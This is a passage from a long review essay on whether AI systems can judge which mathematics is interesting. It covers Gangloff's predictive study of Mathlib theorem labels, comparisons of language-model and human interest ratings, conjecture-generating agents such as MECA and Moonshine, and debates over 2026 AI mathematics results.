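| Fifteen properties and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |
| All fifteen properties | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
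| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Proof/statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Later usage | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |

No single property predicts as well as the combination. Depth, which Hardy valued, comes closest. The size of a proof when every earlier result it uses is replaced by that result's own proof predicts about equally well, at 0.71 to 0.72. This measure is close to the expanded length in the compression theory of Aksenov and colleagues.

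The groups seem to look at different parts of a theorem. Properties of the proof alone reach 0.756 on marked theorems, compared with 0.674 for properties of the statement. On listed theorems, properties of the statement do better, reaching 0.800 compared with 0.744 for the proof.

When Gangloff added later usage to the fifteen properties, it barely changed the AUROC, which moved by 0.000, +0.003 and −0.001 on the three labels. This suggests that a program loses little by judging a theorem before anyone has used it, and it counts against the idea that reuse makes a theorem interesting. In the network that Li and colleagues studied, 38.8% of the items have no citations from other items. A theorem that completes a long development may be famous and still have no further use inside the library, while thousands of other results may use a dull lemma.

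Difficulty, which Minimo rewarded, also adds little to the prediction. Gangloff gave an automatic prover 32 attempts at each of 8,539 theorems. It proved 38.1% of randomly chosen theorems but only 8.2% of labelled ones, so the theorems people single out are harder. But it also proved only 17.5% of unlabelled theorems of similar size from the same file or subfield. Adding difficulty to a model that already had the other properties raised its AUROC by only about 0.01.

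### The judge and the canon

The language-model judge was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no training on the labels. Gangloff asked it to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem, from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark. The final rating is the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so a 60% chance of 3 and a 40% chance of 4 gives 3.4.

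The comparison in the table puts the judge at a slight disadvantage because it was given only the statement. When Gangloff also gave it the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the fifteen properties on marked and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on listed ones. This judge and the study's other one, Llama-3.1-70B, both date from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about how the properties would compare with the best language models of late 2026.

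The judge's lead was similar on every list, and it did slightly worse than the properties on named theorems. If the lead had come simply from recall of famous statements, it should have been largest on the lists of landmarks and vanished on the undergraduate curriculum, and the judge should also have led on named theorems. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, meaning which results mathematicians teach, survey and list as landmarks. Gangloff reaches this conclusion by elimination, since no experiment measured the judge's knowledge of the canon directly.

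Some of the judge's advantage may come from history. Mathematicians value Fermat's Last Theorem partly because it remained unproved for so long, but none of the fifteen properties records how long a problem was open. Gangloff suggests adding this information, perhaps from the database of Erdős problems. A program could use it as soon as it found a proof, but it would describe the mathematical community and not the theorem itself.

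### Shared weights and individual taste

The three groups could differ in what they find interesting. To test this, Gangloff splits each group's weights into a part shared by all three and a deviation specific to that group. If the weights on depth were 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the shared weight would be their average, 0.6, and the deviations would be −0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. The actual procedure fits the shared weights and deviations together and penalizes large weights, so a deviation grows only when it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

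Under the shared weights, a theorem scores higher if it rests on a long chain of results from several subfields, if its proof is long compared with its statement, if it differs from earlier results, and if it has explicit hypotheses. The signs of the weights are more trustworthy than their sizes because some properties are strongly correlated. For example, dependency height and fully expanded proof size have a correlation of 0.96, so the data can't determine how much weight each should get.

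Gangloff then calculates how much of a group's predictable signal survives when the shared weights replace the group's own:

share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 from each score removes the part expected by chance. For marked theorems the share is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 0.258 / 0.283, or 91%. The share is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

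These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because each group's own choices helped determine the shared weights. A stricter test trains the model on one label and applies it to another. Weights trained on named theorems reach only 0.706 on marked ones, which by the same formula is 73% of the signal. Between listed and named theorems, the figure is about 95% in both directions. So the curators and the community that names theorems have very similar preferences, while the contributors who mark main results differ more, caring less about the size of the statement and more about novelty. Part of the difference may come from the purpose of each label, since a list of landmarks is bound to contain deep theorems.

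The fitted weights give no sign that taste differs between subfields. Weights fitted to each subfield separately predicted worse than weights fitted to all of them together, by 0.010 to 0.026. The separate weights were fitted to fewer examples, and whatever they captured about the subfield was too small to make up for that. Tao thought that the right balance between mathematical qualities depends on the field, and he could still be right. An algebraist may prize a classification and a probabilist a sharp estimate, and none of the fifteen properties distinguishes the two.

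Individual mathematicians have detectable tastes. Gangloff examined 500 prolific arXiv authors and treated the results stated in a paper's introduction as the author's choices. Gangloff estimated each author's deviations from the shared weights twice, using a different half of the author's papers each time. The two estimates had an average correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the penalty. The correlation was only 0.01 for halves from different authors, and 0.04 to 0.05 for two random sets of papers from an author's main subject category. An author's taste is therefore stable enough to measure, but knowing it improved the AUROC on new papers by only 0.008.

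*Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found much more pronounced individual taste. Its model also combines weights for a whole population with adjustments for each person, but it applies them to research proposals, which it scores on six criteria such as novelty, generality and depth. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 15 pairs of proposals. Some preferred opposite proposals in the same pair, particularly when each proposal was better on different criteria. Adjusting the weights did not account for some of these disagreements, so the model also needed personal rules that apply only under certain conditions.

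Seven people is a very small sample, and they were not choosing theorems. Still, there are two reasons to think Gangloff's method understates individual taste. First, an author deciding which finished theorems to put in an introduction has less freedom than a researcher deciding what to work on next. Second, a weighted sum can't represent a preference such as liking generality only when the proof stays simple.

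### Asking mathematicians to compare

The ratings that Inglis and Aberdein collected for a single proof varied widely, perhaps only because some people rate more strictly than others. Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, avoided this problem by asking participants which of two equations was more beautiful. They combined the answers from each of several groups into a ranking of 20 equations. The scores from 24 British and 24 Chinese mathematicians correlated at 0.846, and both groups ranked Euler's identity, 1 + e^(iπ) = 0, first. In a second experiment, 31 British mathematicians compared pairs drawn from eight proofs. Scores from random halves of this group correlated at 0.643, and Euclid's proof about primes ranked first.

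Mathematicians also agree about which proofs explain best. *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) used the same method with 38 mathematicians and several proofs of one proposition, and found extremely high agreement.

These studies, which used judgments that people gave directly, support the idea of a large shared component. They don't show that mathematicians have the same reasons for their judgments. In a doctoral thesis, Sa concludes that mathematicians generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what beauty consists of. A model could therefore predict the common ranking well without representing anyone's reasons for it.

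### Research papers and other proof assistants

The model works much worse on ordinary research papers. Gangloff collected about 384,000 results from 20,144 arXiv papers and tried to predict which ones appeared in the papers' introductions. Predictions based on properties of the statement had an AUROC of only 0.529, compared with 0.669 for the judge, and adding these properties to the judge did not improve its score. Predictions based on properties of the proof did better, at 0.626. Adding those properties to the judge, along with the length of the chain of results in the same paper that the proof relies on, raised its score by 0.017.

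Part of the reason is that informal proofs leave most of their dependencies unstated, so a program can't trace all the results a theorem depends on. The task is also harder because a main result must be distinguished from the other theorems and propositions in the same paper, which its authors already thought worth stating, rather than from every minor lemma in its subfield, as in Mathlib.

Formal libraries in other languages make a better test of whether the weights describe more than Mathlib's habits. Gangloff used Metamath, which has a minimal logic, and HOL Light, an older proof assistant. Only five properties are available in all three libraries: statement size, number of hypotheses, proof/statement ratio, dependency height and spread over subfields. The table compares weights fitted in Mathlib with weights fitted in the library itself, using these five properties:

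| Library and label | Labelled results | Mathlib's weights | Library's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath, 100 famous theorems | 74 | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 138 | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, cited from a textbook | 2,285 | 0.547 | 0.580 |
| Metamath, other names | 1,317 | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, 100 famous theorems | 27 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 55 | 0.749 | 0.715 |
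| HOL Light, other names | 90 | 0.536 | 0.741 |

Mathlib's weights sometimes do better than the library's own, probably because a few dozen examples are too few to fit weights accurately. Mathlib's weights fail on results with other names, which in Metamath are mostly elementary rules such as the commutative law. Their AUROC there is 0.416, so they tend to rank these rules below ordinary results. Mathematicians name the commutative law because they refer to it constantly, and it lacks the deep proof that would raise its score.

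The successful transfers are less independent than they look. Some of the listed theorems in Mathlib came from Wiedijk's list of 100 theorems, which also supplied the test in Metamath and HOL Light. Sylow's theorems also bear Sylow's name in every library. The experiment changes the logic and the people who wrote the proofs, but largely keeps the same judgments about which theorems are famous.

### Predicting later choices

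Most of these labels are older than the models that predict them, so the predictions might reflect a theorem's existing reputation. Gangloff therefore chose four dates in Mathlib's history, in 2024 and 2025, trained the model on the curated lists as they stood at each date, and ranked the theorems not yet on them. Theorems that curators added later ranked high, with AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.85. The results were slightly better for theorems whose text had not changed since the date, so later editing does not explain the success.

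The judge did better still, at 0.85 to 0.89. But many of the additions were classical results, such as Roth's theorem, that were famous long before anyone added them to Mathlib. This experiment is mostly about predicting how curators will fill gaps in their lists, which is much easier than predicting what mathematicians will find interesting next.

Predicting citations is a more demanding test. Gangloff collected sentences in later papers that cite a specific numbered result, such as "Theorem 3.2", and tried to predict which of a paper's results would be cited this way. Predictions scored 0.569 using the available properties, 0.591 using the judge and 0.601 using both. The authors' own choices predicted citations better, scoring 0.625 based on whether a result appears in the introduction and whether it is called a theorem or a lemma. The data are noisy because the source files often lacked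 the code that sets the numbering, so Gangloff had to guess which result was "Theorem 3.2".

Language models can learn much more from citations when they compare whole papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period to predict which paper had more citations. On mathematics papers, training raised their best model's accuracy from 79.9% to 89.7%, and that model still reached 86.5% on papers from 2025, after the training period. Their task is easier because they chose pairs with clearly different citation counts, and a paper's title and abstract reveal its topic, which helps a model that has learned which topics are popular.

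To check whether the predictions depend on memory, Gangloff tested 1,418 papers that appeared after the release of all the language models in the study. Both the judge and the fitted properties did better on these papers than on the older ones, probably because the new source files were more complete. Weights fitted to the older papers had an AUROC of 0.587 on the new papers, almost the same as the 0.590 for weights fitted to the new papers. The methods predict authors' choices only modestly well here, but their accuracy doesn't come from the models having read the papers.

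### Definitions

Mathlib's documentation marks 2,735 of 43,306 definitions as main definitions. Later usage was the best predictor of which ones, scoring 0.677, although it had been worthless for theorems. The properties available before anyone uses a definition scored only 0.609, and the judge scored 0.549, barely better than guessing. Weights trained on theorems scored 0.522 on definitions. Gangloff concludes that mathematicians value theorems for what they contain and definitions for what they make possible.

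This fits the history of the Legendre symbol, whose importance became clear over nearly two centuries of further number theory. It is also a serious problem for a program that must decide which definitions to keep. Gangloff took 7,577 definitions that existed in July 2024 and tried to predict which would be among the most used two years later. Once the model included how much people used each definition at the start, the definitions' other properties did not improve its predictions. The suggested remedy is to keep a new definition provisionally, try to prove things with it, and then judge it by the results.

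The contributors who mark main definitions may be able to do better than this. If they write the list along with the rest of the file, they choose definitions before most of the library has used them. They presumably know what they plan to use each definition for, which none of the measured properties captures.

### Choosing between versions of one theorem

A program exploring mathematics will often find several versions of a result and have to choose one. Euclid's theorem, for example, has a weaker version, "there are at least a thousand primes", as well as special cases and generalizations, and all of them can be correct.

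Gangloff used a language model to write variants of 1,467 singled-out results and an automatic prover to check that the variants were true. With trivial variants removed, a predictive model using all the properties ranked the real theorem first in 62% of the groups, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for random choice. But most of this success came from information leaked by the text before the theorem. Some of the properties measure how improbable a statement is under a language model given the preceding part of the file, and the person who wrote that part was leading up to the real theorem. Without these properties, and with trivial variants included again, the predictive model ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for random choice.

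Even this small advantage seems to reflect the way the language model writes variants. When Gangloff left special cases out of the training and removed the properties that count arguments, the trained model ranked the real theorem above a special case in only 16% of pairs. It had apparently learned that certain kinds of variant look longer or shorter, rather than what makes a formulation good.

### How much the weights depend on people

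A program seems to need very little information about people to reproduce much of their ranking. Dependency height scores 0.725 on marked theorems without being fitted to anyone's choices. By the share formula, this is about 80% of the full model's signal, compared with around 65% for listed and named theorems. Much of the remainder comes from adding more properties and learning a few weights. A designer could copy those weights into a mathematics-only system without giving it a human language or any information about individual mathematicians.

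The measurements themselves depend more on people, though. A theorem's height in Mathlib depends on which lemmas the contributors decided to state separately. Six of the fifteen properties also rely on language or embedding models, which are trained on human text.

More importantly, somebody had already thought every theorem in the Mathlib tests worth formalizing, so the model only learned to separate main results from minor ones. If a program generated statements from axioms, the weights might rate some of the junk highly, because they favour short statements with long proofs, such as the consistency statements that Aksenov and colleagues discuss. Gangloff didn't test the weights on machine-made statements, and the trouble with close variants suggests that they wouldn't be enough on their own to judge them.

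Agreement between mathematicians does not prove that they are responding to something objective. Inglis and Aberdein point out that mathematicians can agree because they are all wrong in the same way. Sa and colleagues suggest that mathematicians may agree about famous equations partly because people come to like what they see often. Gangloff accepts this limit and calls the agreement intersubjective, meaning shared within a community. It would become more objective, in Gangloff's sense, as it extended to more communities, but researchers can only test communities of people doing mathematics today.

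The communities in the study also have a lot in common. *Mathlib's values*, a page by the Lean community, explains that the library freely uses the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, which constructive mathematicians avoid. The page calls this choice pragmatic and doesn't claim that it is a better way to do mathematics. It also notes that constructive proofs are often longer and harder. These differences would change several of the properties that Gangloff measured. A library of constructive mathematics, with main results chosen by its own contributors, would therefore be a harder test of the shared weights than another library's version of the same 100 theorems.

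## How language models judge and choose mathematics

Gangloff's fifteen weights are a small model of mathematicians that a researcher fitted deliberately. A language model trained on human text learns a much larger one as a by-product of training, because mathematicians write about what they value as well as what they prove. To predict the words after "this result is interesting because", the model has to estimate what a mathematician would write.

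### What mathematical writing records

Tanswell and Inglis (2025), in *Interesting and Important Mathematics*, searched 5,087 arXiv papers and found 4,423 uses of "interesting" and 6,501 of "important", together about two per paper. Mathematicians applied these words to many things besides definitions, theorems and proofs. They can be blunter in reviews, lecture notes and forum discussions, where they may explain why a question went out of fashion or why a teacher prefers one definition to another.

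A researcher can elicit this knowledge by asking, as Gangloff did with a judge that seems to have learned the canon. But the written record has gaps. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste*, an essay by a mathematician, defines taste as a learned and partly tacit prediction of which problems, definitions and directions will prove fruitful. Mathematicians have mostly passed on the tacit part through apprenticeship. A supervisor who talks a student out of a bad problem rarely publishes the conversation, and an author who settles on one definition usually doesn't list the alternatives. Language models are therefore trained on plenty of praise for choices that worked and much less writing about the choices that mathematicians rejected.

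### How closely models match human ratings

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 language models with 63 people who had college experience of mathematics and 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The researchers recruited the first group through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants.

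For the Prolific group, the researchers took eight problems from American school competitions and wrote a variant of each. One original was to compute 9901 × 101 − 99 × 10101, which is 2. Its variant uses larger numbers but has the same answer. The researchers also included two control problems, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Each participant saw both controls and one version of each of the eight problems. After thinking about a problem for at least a minute, they rated it from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, and explained their ratings. The researchers excluded anyone who rated 28 + 13 above 90 for interest.

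The researchers asked each model to rate every problem 20 times and compared its average ratings with the human averages. They measured agreement by R², the square of the correlation, which is 0 for no linear relationship and 1 for a perfect one. R² ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, and models from the French company Mistral did best. When the researchers split the human raters randomly into halves, the two halves' averages had an R² of 0.72. The best models therefore predicted the average human rating about as well as half of the raters predicted the average of the other half.

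They still had room to improve, because the average of half the raters is noisier than the average of all of them. A standard statistical correction suggests that a perfect predictor would have reached about 0.92. The set of problems is also very small, and recognizing that a problem like 28 + 13 is dull doesn't require taste.

The models' ratings of interest were much more closely related to their ratings of difficulty than people's were. The R² between the two was 0.47 for the average participant's own ratings and at least 0.9 for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Noise may explain part of this gap, since each person rated each problem only once. But an agent that relied on such a model to judge interest might keep choosing harder problems, as Minimo did, and neglect other things that make a problem interesting.

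### Disagreement and reasons

People disagreed about how interesting a problem was, and most models failed to reproduce the spread of their ratings. Suppose three people rate a problem 20, 50 and 80, while a model answers 50 three times. The averages match exactly, but two of the model's ratings would have to move by 30 points to match the human ones, an average of 20 points per rating. This is the Wasserstein distance, which Mishra and colleagues calculated for each problem and then averaged:

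| Ratings compared with the human ratings | Average distance |
|---|---|
| The other half of the human raters | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 21.2 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 21.9 |
| GPT-5 and o3 pooled | 20.6 |
| o3 and three Mistral models pooled | 9.1 |

Of the individual models, Mistral 7B came closest, though it was one of the smallest and weakest in the study. This may be due more to randomness in its answers than to anything it learned about how people differ. Lowering the temperature, which makes a model's answers less random, raised Mistral's distance from 12.4 to 19.0. Pooling different models worked better, even when the researchers chose the pool using some problems and tested it on others.

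Repeated answers are also an indirect test of what a model has learned about disagreement. A model might give its best estimate of the average every time and still be able to describe the range of opinions if asked.

Mishra and colleagues also found only a weak match between models and people on the reasons for finding a problem interesting. The Olympiad competitors rated how important 11 factors, such as a simple and elegant statement, were to them in general. Their answers covered the whole scale from "not important" to "very important", while most models gave one or two different answers per factor in 50 attempts. The weak match largely reflects the same lack of spread, so it is weaker evidence about whether the models know which reasons people have. When the competitors rated actual Olympiad problems, the reasons they chose most often were an elegant statement, an elegant solution and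 a solution that needed no sophisticated techniques.

### Judging problems that models wrote

An autonomous mathematician would have to judge its own ideas, and the evidence on this is less encouraging. Mishra and colleagues asked three models to write 90 interesting competition problems, then discarded the invalid ones by hand. Thirty new participants, who did not know that models had written the problems, gave 360 ratings. Average interest was 59 for Mistral 7B's problems, 62 for o3's and 63 for Qwen 235B Thinking's. These differences were not significant, so the model that best reproduced the spread of human ratings was not significantly better at writing problems that people found interesting.

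The models were poor judges of these problems. The best model's ratings had a correlation of only 0.336 with the human ratings (R² = 0.11). Models that agreed with people about human-written problems were not reliably better on machine-written ones, though the sample was too small to rule out a connection. When the researchers mapped the problems by text similarity, the human-written and machine-written problems formed separate clusters. Machine-written problems may therefore be unfamiliar to a judge that learned from human-written ones.

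The participants' ratings also have problems. In one of Mistral's problems, the solver must find the remainder when d is divided by i, where d = −2w + 17 and 2d − 6w − 6 = 0, and two similar equations determine i. As printed, the equations give d = 11.4, which is not a whole number, so the question has no proper answer. Participants still gave it an average interest rating of 75.3, the second-highest in its batch.

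Experts would probably be harder to fool. In *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry*, Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2024) planned a series of surveys, the first of which would ask experts to list geometry theorems they find interesting or uninteresting and give their reasons. The researchers would turn these reasons into a weighted list of characteristics, then ask different experts to judge theorems that have those characteristics to varying degrees. This would test whether the reasons experts give predict their judgments. The reasons might not, since Sa found that mathematicians agree about which objects are beautiful but not about what beauty consists of. A final survey would ask designers of theorem-finding programs how to build software around the results.

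Gangloff thinks direct expert ratings of matched pairs of theorems, for which he cites a 2026 paper by Quaresma and Graziani, would complement the choices recorded in libraries and papers. Library labels don't include anyone's reasons. Comparing two similar theorems can also remove differences, such as topic or length, that would make a preference hard to interpret.

### How an agent keeps or discards a conjecture

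Several agents built in 2026 use language models both to propose conjectures and to criticize them. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MECA*, give a detailed account of how one such system decides what to keep. MECA starts from a collection of papers or a broad open problem, and passes its ideas through a series of agents:

1. A generator finds the closest known result and proposes a way to go beyond it, perhaps by removing an assumption. New terminology and routine corollaries don't count.
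2. A validator rejects proposals that are flawed, already settled or too slight. MECA then fixes the subject and the permitted assumptions, so that later agents can't replace the problem with an easier one.
3. An explorer turns the proposal into a precise conjecture and looks for partial arguments for or against it. Separate critics check the conjecture and the arguments.
4. A coverage judge decides how much the arguments establish. If they establish too little, the explorer continues. If they seem to settle the whole conjecture, MECA sends it away for verification, because it may no longer be open. The conjecture advances only if there is real progress and one to three precise gaps remain.
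5. A final challenger, which has not seen the arguments, checks the conjecture's value again and tries to prove or refute it directly.

Long and colleagues call a partial argument a mechanism. For each one, MECA records what it requires, what it proves and what is still missing. Their example compares two versions of a step in an optimization method, each built from a different function. Suppose the first function has curvature of at least μ, and the curvatures of the two functions differ by at most ε. The two steps then end at most ε/μ times the length of the second step apart. With μ = 2, ε = 0.1 and a length of 3, the distance is at most 0.15. But the curvature assumptions hold only in a certain region, and a proof that both steps stay inside it is still missing.

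A recorded gap makes a conjecture more approachable by giving a mathematician somewhere to start, but it doesn't make the conjecture important. MECA leaves the judgment of importance mainly to its critics, which compare each proposal with the papers in the collection. The people who chose those papers have therefore already influenced the result.

Long and colleagues tested whether MECA could reach conclusions that mathematicians had thought worth publishing. They chose 20 papers from after 2023 and, for each one, gave MECA notes on seven earlier papers and let it propose up to three conjectures. An evaluator compared the closest conjecture with the paper's result. MECA averaged 69 points out of 100, while a simpler system that drafted, checked and revised its conjectures averaged 48. However, the researchers had used the target paper to define each task, so they had already made much of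 the choice about what to pursue. MECA could not look up the target papers, but its language models may have seen some of them in training.

In a second experiment, Long and colleagues gave 100 of MECA's conjectures to QED, a separate system that writes proofs. They gave it five hours for each conjecture and none of MECA's partial arguments. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. The researchers attributed 44 of the unresolved cases to technical difficulty and the other ten to defects such as missing assumptions. These results are good evidence that most of the conjectures are clear enough to work on and that many are hard, but not that mathematicians would want to know the answers.

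### Borrowing importance from a famous problem

*Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes an agent, also called Moonshine, that looks for the central idea of a classic problem and applies it in a new setting. Its main example starts from the Jacobian conjecture. The Jacobian determinant of a function measures how much the function stretches a small region around a point. If it isn't zero, nearby points have different outputs. The original conjecture is that if a function built from polynomials has a constant, nonzero determinant, then all points, however far apart, have different outputs.

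Many functions have the local property but still send different inputs to the same output. The function that sends (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has the determinant e²ˣ, which is always positive, but increasing y by 2π gives the same output again. Moonshine conjectured that for a simple kind of neural network with n inputs, n outputs and one hidden layer, no two inputs have the same output if the determinant is positive everywhere. With the help of two language models, Moonshine found two proofs for networks with n + 1 hidden units. The case of n hidden units is easy, and Chen and Jiang leave all larger networks open.

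The Neural Jacobian Conjecture is precise and not obviously trivial, so Moonshine did more than pick a problem from a list. But much of the conjecture's appeal comes from its resemblance to a problem that mathematicians had cared about for decades. Chen and Jiang also present it as a single example and say little about how Moonshine filters its candidates, which matters because one good conjecture out of three would suggest much better taste than one out of three thousand.

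### Who chose the problems in 2026

The most famous AI results of 2026 answered questions that people had already asked. In February, an internal OpenAI model attempted ten research problems that experts had set as a challenge (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The problems in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published that summer, had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and OpenAI stressed that they were of substantial interest to researchers in their fields. In *1st August 2026*, Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

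Soon afterwards, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) called these results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that language models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. He argued that if they were, their speed should have produced many more results. He expected his assessment to become outdated quickly.

Gowers also noticed that nearly all the most famous problems language models had solved by then were settled by counterexamples. The models had refuted the Jacobian conjecture and the unit distance conjecture, and had constructed a group that isn't sofic, which roughly means that finite permutations can't approximate it. A counterexample is usually important because of the conjecture it refutes. Group theorists had defined sofic groups and spent years wondering whether every group was sofic. A program that came across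 the same group while exploring at random might have had no reason to examine it further.

Even recognizing a counterexample takes some judgment. Gowers's example is Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. The opposite claim is that for every N, some odd number above N is not such a sum. Vinogradov refuted this, so one could say he found a counterexample, an N above which every odd number is such a sum. Mathematicians don't think of it that way, because the interesting part of the proof is about the large numbers and hardly about N. A program can't identify the interesting part from the logical form of the statement alone.

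In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers generated by an AI model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the papers into 372 groups and had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, OpenAI published results on roughly 9% of the problems. Some results resolve a problem completely and others make substantial progress, according to a summary on Slashdot. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. This time OpenAI also published statistics on how many problems it had attempted.

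Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The model therefore needed very little help once it had a problem. OpenAI supplied the problems, so the release is not evidence that the model could have chosen them. The release also illustrates the Fields Medalists' objection to using famous problems as a benchmark.

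Benchmarks of open problems have the same limitation as evidence of taste. Mathematicians contribute questions from their own research to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems and rate how notable a solution would be. The ratings run from moderate interest within a subfield to a major breakthrough, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says they rest largely on the opinions of an editorial board of mathematicians. An AI system that solved every problem would show great mathematical ability, but it would not have chosen the problems itself.

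Systems that explore more freely usually have a fixed aim too. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures*, a paper from July 2026, notes that such systems have discovered valuable mathematical objects, but their designers optimized them to construct objects rather than to select problems with taste. MECA and Moonshine come closer to choosing their own problems, but they start from papers or famous problems, and neither has a published record of conjectures that mathematicians later adopted.

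### Following up a research programme

In an earlier interview, Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the number theorist Ken Ono said that AI "doesn't know how to generate good questions". He meant questions that drive a theory forward, not the follow-up questions that chatbots suggest. He said that a mathematician who can't solve a hard problem looks for a smaller one that might shed light on it, and could work through 30 such questions over 20 or 30 years. MECA's search for a precise gap is a modest version of this, but it stops once it has a conjecture instead of spending years exploring where it leads.

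OpenAI may have a system that goes further. On October 23, 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematics social network Mathstodon, quoted an essay's prediction that OpenAI would claim signs of "research taste" for an internal model called Bel. The predicted claim is that Bel can start from one problem in a mathematician's research area, then find and exhaust all the related problems in the research programme. This is a second-hand prediction of an announcement, not a report of an experiment, and OpenAI made no such claim in its statement earlier that month.

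If Bel can do this, it chooses problems, but only in a limited sense. It would have to recognize which questions belong together and formulate some that nobody had written down. The mathematician would still have supplied the programme and judged that the area was worth years of work. Solving every related problem is also different from having taste, because the system never has to decide which ones to leave alone. A better test would give Bel enough computing power for only five problems out of a hundred and ask mathematicians what they thought of the five it chose.

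### Telling taste from recall

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about which mathematics people consider important, so a good judgment may be little more than recall. Gangloff's test used papers newer than the judge, which ruled out only that the judge remembered the papers themselves. A new paper's main theorem could still answer a question that earlier papers had called important, and the judge could have learned that from its training data. Human referees use this kind of knowledge too, but taste would be the ability to judge well when earlier work doesn't indicate what is important.

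Researchers could test whether a model's judgments rely on recall by changing a theorem's familiarity while keeping its mathematics the same. They could restate a famous theorem in strange notation, or present an obscure one in the style of a famous one. A model that relies mostly on recall should then change its ratings. Gangloff partly did this by hiding the names of theorems, but a model can often recognize a famous statement without its name. Machine-written problems avoid this difficulty because they have no reputation, and the models that Mishra and colleagues tested did badly on them.

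Another approach is to use a language model whose training text ends at a known date. It would choose among the questions that were open at the time, and researchers would check which ones later mathematicians found fruitful. MECA's test on published papers would be much more convincing with a model like this. However, a choice could take a long time to prove fruitful, as the Legendre symbol did.

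Cases where a model disagrees with the literature are the most informative, because taste and recall give the same answers everywhere else. *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It revived sacrifices that strong players had dismissed as unsound, and top players changed their own style after studying its games. AlphaZero could show that its choices were sound by winning, but a model that prefers a neglected mathematical question cannot. The model may have seen something that people missed, or it may have poor taste.

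Measuring how unusual a conjecture is can't establish whether it is recalled, original or nonsense. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* describes HypothesiX, an agent that scores its conjectures by their Mahalanobis distance from known ones, which gives more weight to differences in features that vary little. If known conjectures have a standard deviation of 2 on one feature and 0.5 on another, a difference of 2 counts as one unit on the first and four on the second. A conjecture with a small distance resembles what mathematicians already like, so the agent may have recalled it, while one with a large distance could be original or nonsense.

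Later citations might help to decide, but a model can influence them. Mishra and colleagues warn that if mathematicians increasingly let AI systems guide their choice of problems, the systems may change both what people work on and what they find interesting. A question could then become important because a well-known model recommended it. To avoid this, researchers could keep the model's choices secret and mix some of them with questions chosen by experts. Mathematicians would work on these questions without knowing where each came from, then judge which had been worth their time.

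## Whether research can proceed without a model of people

If language models turn out to have poor taste, people could keep choosing the problems and leave only the proofs to machines. A mathematics-only system might then do excellent work without any idea of what mathematicians care about. Gowers rejects this division of labour in the abstract of his 2022 Fields Institute talk, *Is mathematical interest just a matter of taste?* He thinks proving statements and knowing which ones are worth proving are so closely linked that a program "that cannot distinguish between interesting and boring statements" won't be able to prove very much.

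### Gowers's argument, step by step

The abstract gives the conclusion without the intermediate steps. *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto* (2022) explains where his thinking about automated proof begins. No program can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. People manage to prove theorems anyway because they attempt only a small part of all statements, the interesting ones with satisfying proofs. The account of proof search by Barkeshli and colleagues supplies most of the rest, and together they suggest this argument:

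1. Blind search cannot find long proofs.
2. A program that finds long proofs must therefore break them up by choosing intermediate statements to prove first.
3. It cannot try every possible intermediate statement, so it must predict which ones are worth trying.
4. Predicting this well requires the ability to tell interesting statements from dull ones.
5. Therefore, a program without this ability will be severely limited in what it can prove.

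The claim about blind search is fairly secure. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that finding a proof takes time

T ≈ b^(αm)

where m is the length of the shortest proof, b is the number of options per step that remain after the program has ruled out unpromising ones, and α is a constant of around 1. The longest proof that a program can find in time T therefore has a length of about log T / (α log b). If b is 2 and α is 1, a computer that is a thousand times faster can only find proofs about ten steps longer.

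The estimate doesn't apply when a fixed procedure determines every step. A program can simplify an arithmetic expression in a million steps without any judgment. Barkeshli and colleagues also suspect that people look better at finding proofs than they are, since the theorems people have proved are partly the ones whose proofs were easy to find.

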